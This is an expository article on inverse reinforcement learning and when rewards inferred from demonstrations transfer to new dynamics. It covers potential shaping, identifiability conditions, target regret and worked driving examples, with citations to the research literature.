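# Transfer of learned rewards to new dynamics

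## Rewards, dynamics and what demonstrations leave undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. An algorithm observes an expert, such as a person driving to work, and infers a reward function that scores each step of the drive so that the expert's decisions earn a high total. Another agent can then use this reward as its own goal, often in a different car or city where the same turn of the wheel has different effects. The transfer succeeds if maximising the inferred reward in the new setting leads to the same behaviour as maximising the expert's real reward there. It can fail even when the inferred reward explains every action the expert took, because many rewards explain the same actions but can lead to different behaviour in a new setting.

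### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. For the driver, a *state* s records where the car is and what the traffic looks like, and an *action* a is a manoeuvre such as braking or turning left. The *dynamics*, or transition law, are the probabilities P(s'|s,a) of reaching each next state s' after action a in state s. They depend on the road and the car, not on what the driver wants. For example, braking before a bend nearly always slows the car on dry tarmac, but on ice the car may slide off the road. The *reward function* R(s,a,s') represents what the driver wants by assigning a number to each transition. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29. A distribution over starting states completes the model.

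A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. One drive produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … with the return

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

and J(π) is the average return over the drives that the policy and the dynamics generate together. The *value* V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The *Q-function* fixes the first action as well: Q(s,a) is the expectation of R(s,a,s') + γV(s') when s' comes from P(·|s,a). Their difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is the *advantage function*, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state. If turning left at the station costs the driver two units of return compared with the usual way of driving on from there, its advantage is −2. Under an optimal policy no action has a positive advantage, and the best actions have an advantage of exactly zero.

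The *occupancy measure* μ(s,a) is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses the normalised form, which is (1 − γ) times the expected sum of γᵗ over the steps t at which the pair occurs. When the reward depends only on s and a, expected return is the sum of μ(s,a)R(s,a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. The dynamics affect this sum only by determining which occupancy measures are possible, since the flow into each state must balance the flow out of it. Moving to a new city therefore changes the possible occupancy measures but not the reward for each pair, provided that the learned reward was correct to begin with.

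### Why learn a reward

The obvious alternative to learning a reward is to copy the policy. Ng and Russell, who set out the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), preferred the reward, calling it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) attributes the argument for this to Russell. Even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a copied policy useless, and the policy is hard to repair. The reward still applies after the change, so the learner can use it to plan again. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway, where recorded merges can reveal a typical driver's preferences about speed and safety that a designer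 would struggle to specify.

This argument is hard to fault when it concerns the expert's true reward. But an IRL algorithm returns a reward that fits the demonstrations, and whether that reward transfers to new dynamics as well as the true reward depends on how much the demonstrations constrain it.

### Two models of the expert

To infer a reward from behaviour, an algorithm needs an assumption about how the two are related. The simplest is that the expert is *optimal* and always takes an action with the highest Q-value. For a reward that depends only on the state, Ng and Russell turned this into a test. Call the expert's action in every state a₁, write P₁ and Pₐ for the transition matrices of a₁ and of any other action a, and list the rewards in a vector R. The expert is optimal exactly when, for every a,

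(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry. The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the expert's value function, so the condition is that the expert's action leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The transition matrices sit inside the test, so a reward that passes under one set of dynamics can fail under another. The all-zero reward passes under all of them, as The Gradient points out, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell chose among the survivors by favouring rewards that are small and that separate the best action clearly from the next best. That is a sensible preference, but it is the algorithm designer's and carries no information about the driver.

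People also make mistakes, and under strict optimality a single wrong turn can contradict every interesting reward. The *soft-optimal* expert is the common remedy. This expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus,

E[Σ γᵗ(R(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(·|sₜ)))],

where the entropy H is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its choices, and α > 0 sets the weight of the bonus. The solution takes action a with probability exp(A_soft(s,a)/α), where A_soft is the advantage computed with the bonus included. Every action keeps some probability, and better actions get more. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the attraction: the model can treat a driver's lapses as random errors, so no set of demonstrations is impossible under it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,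 offer a more psychological defence. A traveller with limited powers of planning may well prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes, because the direct train is harder to get wrong.

The randomness helps identify rewards because the action frequencies show how much the soft Q-values differ. If α = 1 and a soft-optimal driver goes straight on 60 per cent of the time and left 20 per cent, the two soft Q-values differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. An optimal driver who always goes straight on shows only which of the two actions is better, not by how much. The related *Boltzmann-rational* expert applies the same exponential rule to the ordinary optimal Q-values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this expert's demonstrations leave exactly the same features of the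 reward undetermined as the soft-optimal expert's do.

### The potential-shaping theorem

The best-known of these open features comes from a result that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, originally about designing rewards and not about inferring them. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to each state. *Potential shaping* replaces the reward R with

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

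If Φ is higher near the office, the new reward adds to R when the driver gets closer and subtracts from it when the driver moves away. The theorem is that R and R' have the same optimal policies under any dynamics.

The proof is a telescoping sum. Over the first n steps of a trajectory the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Φ is bounded because there are finitely many states, and γ is below 1, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. The return of the whole trajectory therefore changes from G to G − Φ(s₀). However long the detour, this correction depends only on where the drive began, which the driver cannot change. V and Q both drop by Φ(s) in each state s, so the advantage function and the ranking of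 policies stay the same.

This argument does not depend on the transition probabilities, so the result holds in every environment. Gleave and Toyer extend it to the soft-optimal expert. They show that the shaped soft Q-function plus Φ(s) satisfies the equation that defines the original soft Q-function. That equation has a single solution, so the two Q-functions differ only by Φ(s), which cancels in the soft advantage and therefore does not affect the policy.

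Potential shaping preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that, rescaling aside, it is also the only class of reward changes sure to do so when the dynamics are unknown. The guarantee applies only when the shaping term depends on the actual next state. An algorithm that stores its reward by state and action has already averaged that term over the source dynamics, so shaping that was harmless there can change the optimal policy under new dynamics.

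### What the demonstrations leave open

The *source* is the environment where the expert acted. An *unidentified component* of a reward is any part that can change without changing the behaviour observed in the source. Potential shaping is one example. When rewards depend on state and action, the shaping terms form a space with as many dimensions as there are states, according to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. In a town with 100 states and three manoeuvres, the reward has 300 entries, and even a complete record of a soft-optimal driver's policy leaves 100 of those 300 dimensions undetermined.

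Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. A constant potential k adds γk − k at each step, so k = −c/(1 − γ) raises all rewards by c. This is harmless in a process that never ends. When a task ends, Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states, so a bonus of c for each step before arrival no longer counts as shaping, and it would reward the driver for taking longer.

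Doubling all rewards does not change an optimal driver's choices, but it makes a soft-optimal driver less random, as Gleave and Toyer note, because the entropy bonus then counts for less relative to the reward. The scale of the reward can therefore be inferred from soft-optimal behaviour, but only if α is known, since doubling both R and α produces the same policy.

Rewards that depend on the next state bring in a further freedom, to which Skalse and colleagues gave the name *S'-redistribution*. It changes rewards across the possible next states while keeping their expected value under the source dynamics:

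E[R₁(s,a,s')] = E[R₂(s,a,s')], with s' drawn from P(·|s,a), for every s and a.

Suppose the main road is clear with probability 0.8 and jammed with probability 0.2, and the driver values taking it at 1 either way because it is well lit. A learned reward of 2 for the clear road and −3 for the jammed one has the same mean, 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, so no demonstration in this city can distinguish the learned reward from the driver's. For transitions that never happen in the source, the definition allows any reward value. This freedom disappears if the reward may depend only on state and action, though Skalse and Abate warn that replacing R(s,a,s') with its average is valid only for one transition law.

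Demonstrations also barely constrain the rewards in places the expert never goes. An optimal driver avoids most streets, and the rewards there can take almost any values, as long as the transitions out of the visited area don't make leaving it attractive. A soft-optimal driver eventually tries everything, so with unlimited data only unreachable states would go unobserved. But real datasets are finite, and they may contain almost no information about a street that such a driver enters once in ten thousand trips.

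Skalse and colleagues proved that a soft-optimal expert's complete policy determines the reward up to shaping and S'-redistribution, with no other ambiguity. An optimal expert's policy is consistent with many more rewards, because any reward that keeps the same actions optimal in each state fits it, regardless of how much better those actions are than the others. Ruling out the all-zero reward requires the stronger assumption that the expert gives some probability to every optimal action. Under a zero reward every action is optimal, so the expert would have to take all of them with some probability.

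Ambiguity in the reward does not matter while the learner stays in the source environment, because every reward that reproduces the full set of the expert's optimal actions leads to an optimal policy there.

### Measuring transfer

To find out what happens elsewhere, researchers follow a common procedure. An algorithm learns a reward R̂ from an expert in the source. A learner then moves to the *target*, an environment that in the basic case has the same states, actions and true reward R but different dynamics, and computes from scratch a policy π̂ that is optimal for R̂ there. Finally the experimenter scores π̂ with R. *Target regret* is the true return lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one:

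target regret = max over π of J_T(π; R) − J_T(π̂; R),

where J_T is expected return under the target dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the same difference, with the entropy bonus (or a similar regulariser) counted in the return, and call a reward ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if the loss is at most ε under every one of them. Their regulariser also guarantees that π̂ is unique. Without it, a reward may have several optimal policies in the target with very different true returns, and the regret depends on which one the learner happens to pick.

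Measuring the difference in true value avoids the problems of comparing the two rewards or the two policies directly, both of which Arora and Doshi considered. Two rewards can look far apart yet induce identical behaviour, or agree almost everywhere yet induce very different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree can also mislead, since one wrong action at the critical moment may ruin the task.

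Suppose the alternative to the well-lit main road is a side street worth 0.5, and the choice doesn't affect the rest of the drive. In the source, the main road's average learned reward is 1, so the learner takes it and the regret is zero. In a target city where the main road is jammed half the time, its average learned reward falls to 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. The learner switches to the side street, but the main road's true value is still 1, so the regret is 0.5.

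The calculation requires the true reward, which nobody knows for a human driver. Fu and colleagues therefore trained an artificial expert on a reward they had written themselves and did not give that reward to the IRL algorithm.

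## How a harmless shaping term becomes harmful under new dynamics

A reward table indexed by state and action has a single number for "turn left at the station", wherever the turn leads. It can hold potential shaping only as an average over the source dynamics P, so a shaped reward takes the form

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ(PΦ)(s,a) − Φ(s),

where (PΦ)(s,a) is the sum of P(s'|s,a)Φ(s') over all next states. Suppose that Φ is higher near the office and that a left turn brings the driver closer to it. The entry for the left turn then includes a bonus. If the learner moves to a city where the same turn leads away from the office, the bonus is still in the table.

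Skalse and Abate explain this through the two changes to a reward that a soft-optimal expert's behaviour cannot rule out, potential shaping and S'-redistribution. When rewards are defined over state-action pairs, shaping is pure only if the potential is constant. Any other potential combines shaping with S'-redistribution, which preserves behaviour under only one transition law.

### The error in the target

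Write P' for the target's dynamics. The shaping that would be harmless there is γP'Φ − Φ, so it helps to add and subtract γP'Φ:

r̂ = (r + γP'Φ − Φ) + γ(P − P')Φ.

The bracket is the true reward plus valid shaping for the target, so it has the right optimal policies. The remaining term, e = γ(P − P')Φ, is a real change to the reward. For each state and action, it equals the average potential of the next state in the source minus that in the target, multiplied by the discount factor γ. This error is zero wherever the two transition laws agree or differ only in how they divide probability among states of equal potential, as when a new one-way system diverts the driver to a street just as close to the office.

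Fu and colleagues made the same point for deterministic dynamics, where each action leads to one next state and the table stores that state's potential. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) uses this point to explain why rewards from adversarial imitation learning fail when the dynamics change, and adds that those rewards also depend on the learner's policy.

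The error also limits the regret. Let B(π) be the expected discounted sum of e that a policy π collects in the target. Valid shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so

J_T(π; r̂) = J_T(π; r) − E[Φ(s₀)] + B(π).

The learner's policy π̂ has the highest return under r̂, at least as high as that of the truly optimal policy π\*. Substituting the equation for both policies and rearranging gives

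target regret ≤ B(π̂) − B(π\*).

The learner can lose no more true return than its policy gains in spurious reward over the right one. A cruder bound needs no knowledge of either policy. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between P(·|s,a) and P'(·|s,a), which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no next state. No single error then exceeds γδ(max Φ − min Φ) in size, and summing over time gives

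target regret ≤ 2γδ(max Φ − min Φ)/(1 − γ).

A small change in the dynamics is safe if the potential Φ varies little. But the demonstrations do not identify Φ, so we cannot tell from them how much it varies.

If the designer knew Φ, they could easily repair the reward by recomputing the shaping term for the new dynamics. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) treats the dynamics as an input to the shaped reward and computes the average potential from them. This shaping preserves the soft-optimal policy under every transition law, as long as the average is computed with the current law. A designer who has only a table of the sum r̂ cannot make this repair, because nobody can tell which part of an entry is shaping. State-only rewards are appealing because they have no entry per action in which to store the average.

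### Swapping two actions

A small example with γ = 0.9 shows the damage. From state A, action L leads to X, where the reward is 1 at every step forever, and action R leads to Y, where the reward is always 0. The actions at A give no reward. The optimal values are V\*(X) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, V\*(Y) = 0 and V\*(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9.

When Φ = V\*, the learned reward at A is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for L and 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 for R. It is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 at X and also 0 at Y. L is still the better action in the source, so the learned reward is fully consistent with the expert's behaviour there.

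In the target, the two actions swap effects, so L leads to Y and R leads to X. The learner replans with full knowledge of the new dynamics.

| Action at A | Leads to | True return | Learned return, stored by (s,a) | Learned return, stored by (s,a,s') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Y | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| R | X | 9 | −9 | 0 |

When the reward is stored by state and action, the learner picks L, whose true return is 9 lower than R's. The error e is +9 for L and −9 for R, so B(π̂) − B(π\*) is 18. This offsets R's true lead of 9 and puts L ahead by 9 under the learned reward. The cruder bound is 180 because it includes a possible error at every step, although the dynamics change only at A.

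The same shaping causes no error if the reward is stored by transition. The reward for going from A to Y is 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 and the reward for going from A to X is 0, whichever action causes the move, so the learner picks R. To do this, the learner needs correct entries for "L leads to Y" and "R leads to X", two transitions that never happened in the source. The shaping formula supplies them here, but an algorithm that fits each entry separately to demonstrations would have no data for either.

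Scaling down the shaping term can prevent the harm. With Φ = kV\*, the stored reward for R at A is −9k, and X gives a reward of 1 − k at each step. In the target, L has a learned return of 0 and R has −9k + 9(1 − k) = 9 − 18k. The learner correctly chooses R when k is below one half, but above one half it chooses L and loses the full 9.

### The advantage function as a reward

With Φ = V\*, the learned reward is r + γPV\* − V\* = Q\* − V\*, the advantage function of the source environment. This is an excellent reward within a single environment. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) note that Ng, Harada and Russell singled out V\* as a particularly desirable potential because the immediate reward then contains all the information needed for a good decision. In their tests on 100 small problems, a standard algorithm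 learned faster from the advantage function, or even an estimate of it, than from the true reward.

The source advantage has a maximum of 0 in every state, and this same property prevents it from working as a reward under new dynamics. Knox and colleagues prove that if the highest reward in every state is 0, the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal. No return can exceed 0, and an agent can always get 0 by picking the zero-reward action in each state it reaches. This holds whatever the transition probabilities are. An agent that maximises the source advantage in a new environment therefore acts as the expert did in the old one, even if its actions now have different effects. For a soft-optimal expert, the advantage is α log π(a|s), where π is the expert's policy. With this advantage as the reward, every soft value is 0 because the action probabilities in each state add up to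 1, so the soft-optimal policy is π under any dynamics.

A learner whose reward is the advantage function has therefore copied the expert's policy indirectly, which defeats the purpose of learning a reward. Fu and colleagues call such a reward "entangled" with the dynamics. In a 2017 test on small random problems, they moved an entangled reward to a new transition matrix, and the resulting policy did only slightly better than random choice.

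Copying can still be right when the dynamics change. Suppose the swap in the example is partial, so that in the target L leads to X with probability 1 − q and to Y with probability q, and R does the reverse. The learner picks L for every q, which is the right choice up to q = 0.5. Above that, the loss is 9(2q − 1), or 5.4 at q = 0.8. The advantage function and the expert's policy both transfer as long as the expert's old action remains the best one.

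An algorithm can easily arrive at this reward by accident. A theorem that *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates from earlier work lists every state-action reward that explains a soft-optimal policy:

r_v(s,a) = α log π(a|s) − γΣ P(s'|s,a)v(s') + v(s),

for any function v of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and v is the soft value function under that reward. Choosing the expert's true value function V gives the true reward. Choosing v = 0 gives the advantage. Any other choice gives the true reward plus shaping with Φ = V − v, averaged over P. All of them fit the demonstrations equally well, so an algorithm that puts no restriction on the reward has nothing in the data to steer it away from v = 0.

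### A changed discount factor

Storing the reward by transition protects it against new dynamics but not against a new discount factor. Shaping computed with γ₁ splits, for a learner that discounts with γ₂, into

γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s').

The bracketed term is valid shaping for the new learner. The remaining term is a spurious reward for entering each state, proportional to that state's potential. If the new learner is more patient (γ₂ > γ₁), this term penalises entering states with high potential.

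Skalse and Abate illustrate this with three states. An agent in s₀ can go to s₂ directly or through s₁. Adding γ₁X to the reward for moving from s₀ to s₁ and subtracting X from the reward for moving from s₁ to s₂ is shaping with a potential of X at s₁ and 0 elsewhere. With γ₁ = 0.9 and X = 100, the detour gains 90 immediately and loses 100 one step later. That loss is discounted to 90, so the two changes cancel. With γ₂ = 0.99, the loss is discounted only to 99, which makes the detour 9 units worse. If the detour was better by less than 9 under the true reward, the learner now takes the direct route.

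This can provably happen in any environment where actions affect the next state. If shaping cannot be detected in the expert's behaviour, then for any two different discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, some rewards that fit the behaviour have the wrong optimal policies. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how differently two rewards rank policies, some of the rewards that fit are a distance of 1 apart. This is true even if the discount factors are almost equal, because the shaping term can be arbitrarily large. For a fixed potential Φ, the loss is at most |γ₁ − γ₂|(max Φ − min Φ)/(1 − γ₂), so a slight change of discount does little harm to a reward with little shaping.

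When an advantage function is used as the reward, the discount factor does not affect the optimal policy, because the optimal value of every future state is 0. Knox and colleagues count this as a benefit when a designer has no principled way to choose γ, but it is a defect when the learner should be more patient than the expert. Suppose an expert with γ = 0.9 can take 5 now or wait ten steps for 10. Waiting is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 10, about 3.5, so the expert takes the 5. At γ = 0.99 waiting is worth about 9.0, but a learner rewarded with the expert's advantage function still takes the 5 and loses a return of about 4.

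This problem matters in practice when the expert is human. Most IRL algorithms assume a constant γ, but Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that even if an algorithm models the expert's hyperbolic discounting correctly, the expert's behaviour leaves the reward too ambiguous to determine what an agent with ordinary exponential discounting should do.

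### Constant offsets when episodes can end

A constant offset in the reward is harmless in a task that never ends, but it matters when episodes can end, because over n steps an offset of c adds c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the return. For example, suppose a source task gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the learned reward is 2 too low, at −1 per step. The target task adds an exit that ends the episode with no further reward. At γ = 0.9, staying has a true return of 10 but a learned return of −10, so the learner exits at once and loses the true return of 10.

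This happens because most software, often implicitly, counts everything after the episode ends as zero. If the offset continued after the exit, leaving would have a learned return of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20 and the learner would stay. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that if the potential is learned, designers have to explicitly impose the usual safeguard of zero potential in terminal states.

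Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found the problem in adversarial imitation learning. These algorithms train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and reward the learner for actions that resemble the expert's. The common reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it encourages the learner to stay in the episode, while the alternative, log D, is never positive and encourages it to leave. In one of their examples, the expert walks from s₁ to s₂ and on to a goal, but the learner can step back from s₂ to s₁ and collect the first reward again. At γ = 0.99, the direct path earns more than looping only if the reward for the first step is below about 2 per cent of the reward for the last. An optimal discriminator sets it at about 63 per cent, so the learner earns more by looping.

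Their experiments suggest that a reward offset alone can produce results that look like successful imitation. With an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for everything, a simulated hopping robot reached about a third of the expert's score, because a constant positive reward was enough to teach it not to fall. On a robot-arm task that required speed, the same reward formula failed completely despite 600 expert trajectories. Learning a separate reward for the state after an episode ends solved the task.

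Later work is divided on whether this step is necessary. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that rewards which can take either sign overcome both biases. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already observed agents ending episodes early with such a reward, because the discriminator easily recognises the learner's actions at the start of training and most rewards are therefore negative. Allowing both signs makes the right offset possible but does not ensure that the algorithm finds it. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for built-in bias with two tasks in which the agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Every step gives a reward of 1 in one task and −1 in the other, so a biased algorithm fails one of them.

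Knox and colleagues found the same problem with rewards learned from preferences between equal-length pieces of behaviour, where adding a constant to every reward leaves the fit unchanged. They added zero-reward steps after the end of each episode to the training data, which brought the highest learned reward in each state closer to 0 but did not remove the error. Across 1,080 runs, they compared planning with the learned function as a reward against taking its highest-rated action in each state. In 73 of the 75 runs where the two methods performed differently, the researchers had correctly predicted the better one from whether the best loop in the environment had a positive or a negative total learned reward.

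Many researchers avoid the issue by giving all episodes the same length, and the documentation for imitation, a software library for these algorithms, warns against environments with variable-length episodes. A fixed length removes the bias in the source environment, but it also removes any evidence about the offset, so the problem returns if episodes in the target environment can end early.

### States the expert never visited

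New dynamics can also take the learner to states that the demonstrations do not cover. Skalse and colleagues point out that no guarantee is possible when the source and target have very different reachable states, because the learned reward in the new states depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in preference among rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well.

A common choice is to favor small rewards, which sets unsupported entries to 0. When the learned reward is an advantage function, this is the most optimistic default possible, since 0 is also the reward for the expert's best actions. If a flood in the target environment diverts traffic to an underpass that no demonstration covers, the learner will rate driving through the water as highly as anything the expert did. A pessimistic default would instead keep the learner off a good bypass that was built after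 the expert's last trip.

Even if the dynamics stay the same, a new starting point can put the learner in states that the expert's recorded trips never reached. If all the trips began at one depot, for example, a learner starting from a depot across town can be on unfamiliar streets from the first step. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls transfer to a new starting distribution trivial to guarantee, since two rewards with the same optimal policies still share those policies wherever the agent begins, but its analysis takes the expert's whole policy as given, including what the expert would do in unvisited states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour exclude unvisited states from their guarantees by assuming that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, which holds, for example, if an episode can start in any state.

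## Rewards over states, state-action pairs or transitions

Before learning starts, the designer can choose what the reward may depend on, which determines whether it can include averaged shaping. A state-only reward cannot include averaged shaping, but it also cannot represent the driver's dislike of left turns.

| Reward over | Can express | Left open by a soft-optimal expert's policy |
|---|---|---|
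| State, R(s) | Being at the office, or on an icy road | A constant, or more if the actions have too similar effects |
| State and action, R(s,a) | Also the fuel that hard acceleration burns | Shaping, averaged over the source dynamics |
| State and next state, R(s,s') | R(s), plus a toll for crossing a bridge | Shaping, and any redistribution that keeps the expected reward of every action |
| Full transition, R(s,a,s') | All of these, and a penalty for braking hard and still skidding | Shaping and S'-redistribution |

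In a single environment, the choice between rewards over states, state-action pairs or transitions is mostly a matter of convenience. A reward for actions can even become a reward for states if we add states that record actions, such as one recording that the driver has just braked hard. But Skalse and colleagues warn that this equivalence may fail when the reward must be learned, because the data may contain no information about the added states.

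State-only rewards are appealing because they have the fewest unknowns. In the town with 100 states and three manoeuvres, the driver's policy supplies 200 independent numbers. That leaves 100 of a state-action reward's 300 dimensions undetermined, but it is twice as many numbers as a state-only reward needs.

### State-only rewards and linked states

Fu and colleagues proved that state-only rewards transfer to new dynamics under certain conditions. They call a learned reward *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under each of them. Two states are *linked* if some state can lead to both in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. Dynamics that link every pair of states satisfy the *decomposability condition*. By their theorem, if the true reward is state-only and the source dynamics satisfy this condition, any state-only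 reward that reproduces the expert's soft-optimal policy is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

The proof starts from two state-only rewards, r and r', with the same soft-optimal policy. Their soft Q-functions can differ only by some function f(s), which gives

r'(s) − r(s) = γE[f(s')|s,a] − f(s).

The left side does not depend on the action, so the average of f over the next states must be the same for every action. Fu and colleagues conclude that f is the same for all states reachable from s in one step. Since links connect all the states in the environment, f is constant everywhere, and r' equals r plus a constant.

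Equal averages imply equal values if each action has only one possible outcome, but not if outcomes are random. Suppose there are two states, X and Y, and two actions, each of which leads to X or Y with equal probability from either state. X and Y are linked, but the average of f is (f(X) + f(Y))/2 for both actions, whatever f is. A soft-optimal expert picks each action half the time under every state-only reward, so every such reward fits the expert's behavior. Suppose the true reward is 1 in X and 0 in Y, and the algorithm returns the reverse. In a target environment where one action leads to X and the other to Y, a learner using the returned reward goes to Y and stays there. At γ = 0.9, its true return is 9 below the optimum from either starting state.

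Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, raise the same objection with an environment that has only one action. Ordinary weather causes the same problem as these contrived-looking cases. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies *exogenous* variables, such as weather or stock prices, whose next value depends only on their current one. If both sun and rain can follow today's weather, the sunny and rainy versions of a street are linked. But no action changes the probability of either, so a state-only reward can contain a term γE[Φ(w')|w] − Φ(w), where w is the weather, that never affects behaviour. The paper proves that no number of experts can remove this ambiguity for general state-action rewards.

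The leftover weather term is harmless as long as the learner cannot influence the weather in the target environment, because every policy collects the same amount of it. The risk is more realistic with stock prices, where a reward learned from a small investor may mislead a large fund whose own trades move the market.

### The exact condition

Cao and colleagues give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Write P_a for the transition matrix of action a and choose one action a₀ for comparison. A soft-optimal policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when the constant functions are the only solutions of

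(P_a − P_{a₀})f = 0 for every action a.

One can check this by stacking the difference matrices vertically and computing the rank, which must be |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In the coin-flip example, the two actions have the same matrix, so the rank is 0 when it should be 1.

Linked states do suffice under deterministic dynamics, because each row of a difference matrix then compares f at just two next states and the original proof works. Linked states also suffice if, in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent next-state distributions equals the number of possible next states.

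Without links, the reward cannot be identified, whatever the dynamics. Suppose every move from the home side of a river leads to the office side, and every move from the office side leads back to the home side. At γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of each home-side state and subtracting 10 from that of each office-side state changes no decision, because the loss of 10 comes one step after the gain of 9 and is discounted to 9. If the target dynamics allow staying on the home side, the learner can collect the spurious 9 at every step.

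Fu and colleagues suggest that adding a transition from each state to itself would satisfy their condition. This helps if the driver gets a separate action for waiting. Giving every action the same chance of leaving the driver in place also links the states, but the effect cancels out when the actions are compared, so the ambiguity remains.

The exact condition can also hold too weakly to be useful. Suppose the left action leads to X with probability 0.51 and the right action with probability 0.49, and being in X is worth 1 more than being in Y. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, a soft-optimal expert goes left 50.45 per cent of the time. Distinguishing this from an even split would take roughly 50,000 observed choices. Cao and colleagues recommend looking at the singular values of the matrix in such systems of equations, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. One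 singular value is always zero because of the constant. If the next smallest is close to zero, small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the reward.

### Large random environments

Transition matrices are often unknown, so Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a condition that holds in nearly all large environments. They average the transition matrices over the expert's actions to get a single matrix P and argue that, as γ approaches 1, a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics if and only if

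rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

The proof averages the equation for r' − r over the expert's actions. This discards the comparison between actions, which is the only evidence about f. In the coin-flip example, every entry of P is one half and P − I has the required rank of 1, but every state-only reward still fits.

The condition is not necessary either. Suppose the expert can move from S to X or Y, or wait at S, but can never leave X or Y. The choices at S reveal the values of all three states up to a constant, so the reward is identified, but P − I has rank 1 and the condition requires rank 2. This rank measures whether the expert's movements settle in a single connected part of the environment.

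To study large environments, Zhang and colleagues draw each row of P at random from all possible probability distributions. They prove that P − I then has one singular value of 0 and that the others are close to 1, with a gap that shrinks at least as fast as about |S|^(−1/4). Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states are consistent with this result. They infer that the reward can be identified robustly in large environments, and that the poor transfer of adversarial IRL must come from the reinforcement learning algorithm used in training.

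The singular values are close to 1 mainly because of the identity matrix I, which has nothing to do with the expert's choices. The exact condition is less reassuring. If two actions have independently drawn random matrices, the difference between the matrices has the required rank with probability 1, but its largest singular value is only about 2√(2/|S|), or 0.09 for 900 states and 0.06 for 2,500. Every action scatters the agent over the whole environment, so the expert's choice of action matters less as the number of states grows. In driving, each manoeuvre leads to only a few nearby states, so a result about random matrices has little bearing on whether a reward learned there will transfer.

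### Whether only state-only rewards can transfer

Fu and colleagues' second theorem is a converse of the first. If the true reward is state-only, any reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must be state-only too. The proof uses an example with three states, where action a leads from S to A, action b leads from S to B, and both A and B lead back to S. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. A learned reward that gives these rewards one step earlier, 1 for action a in S and −1 for action b, has the same optimal policy. When a and b swap effects, the learner still chooses a and keeps visiting B.

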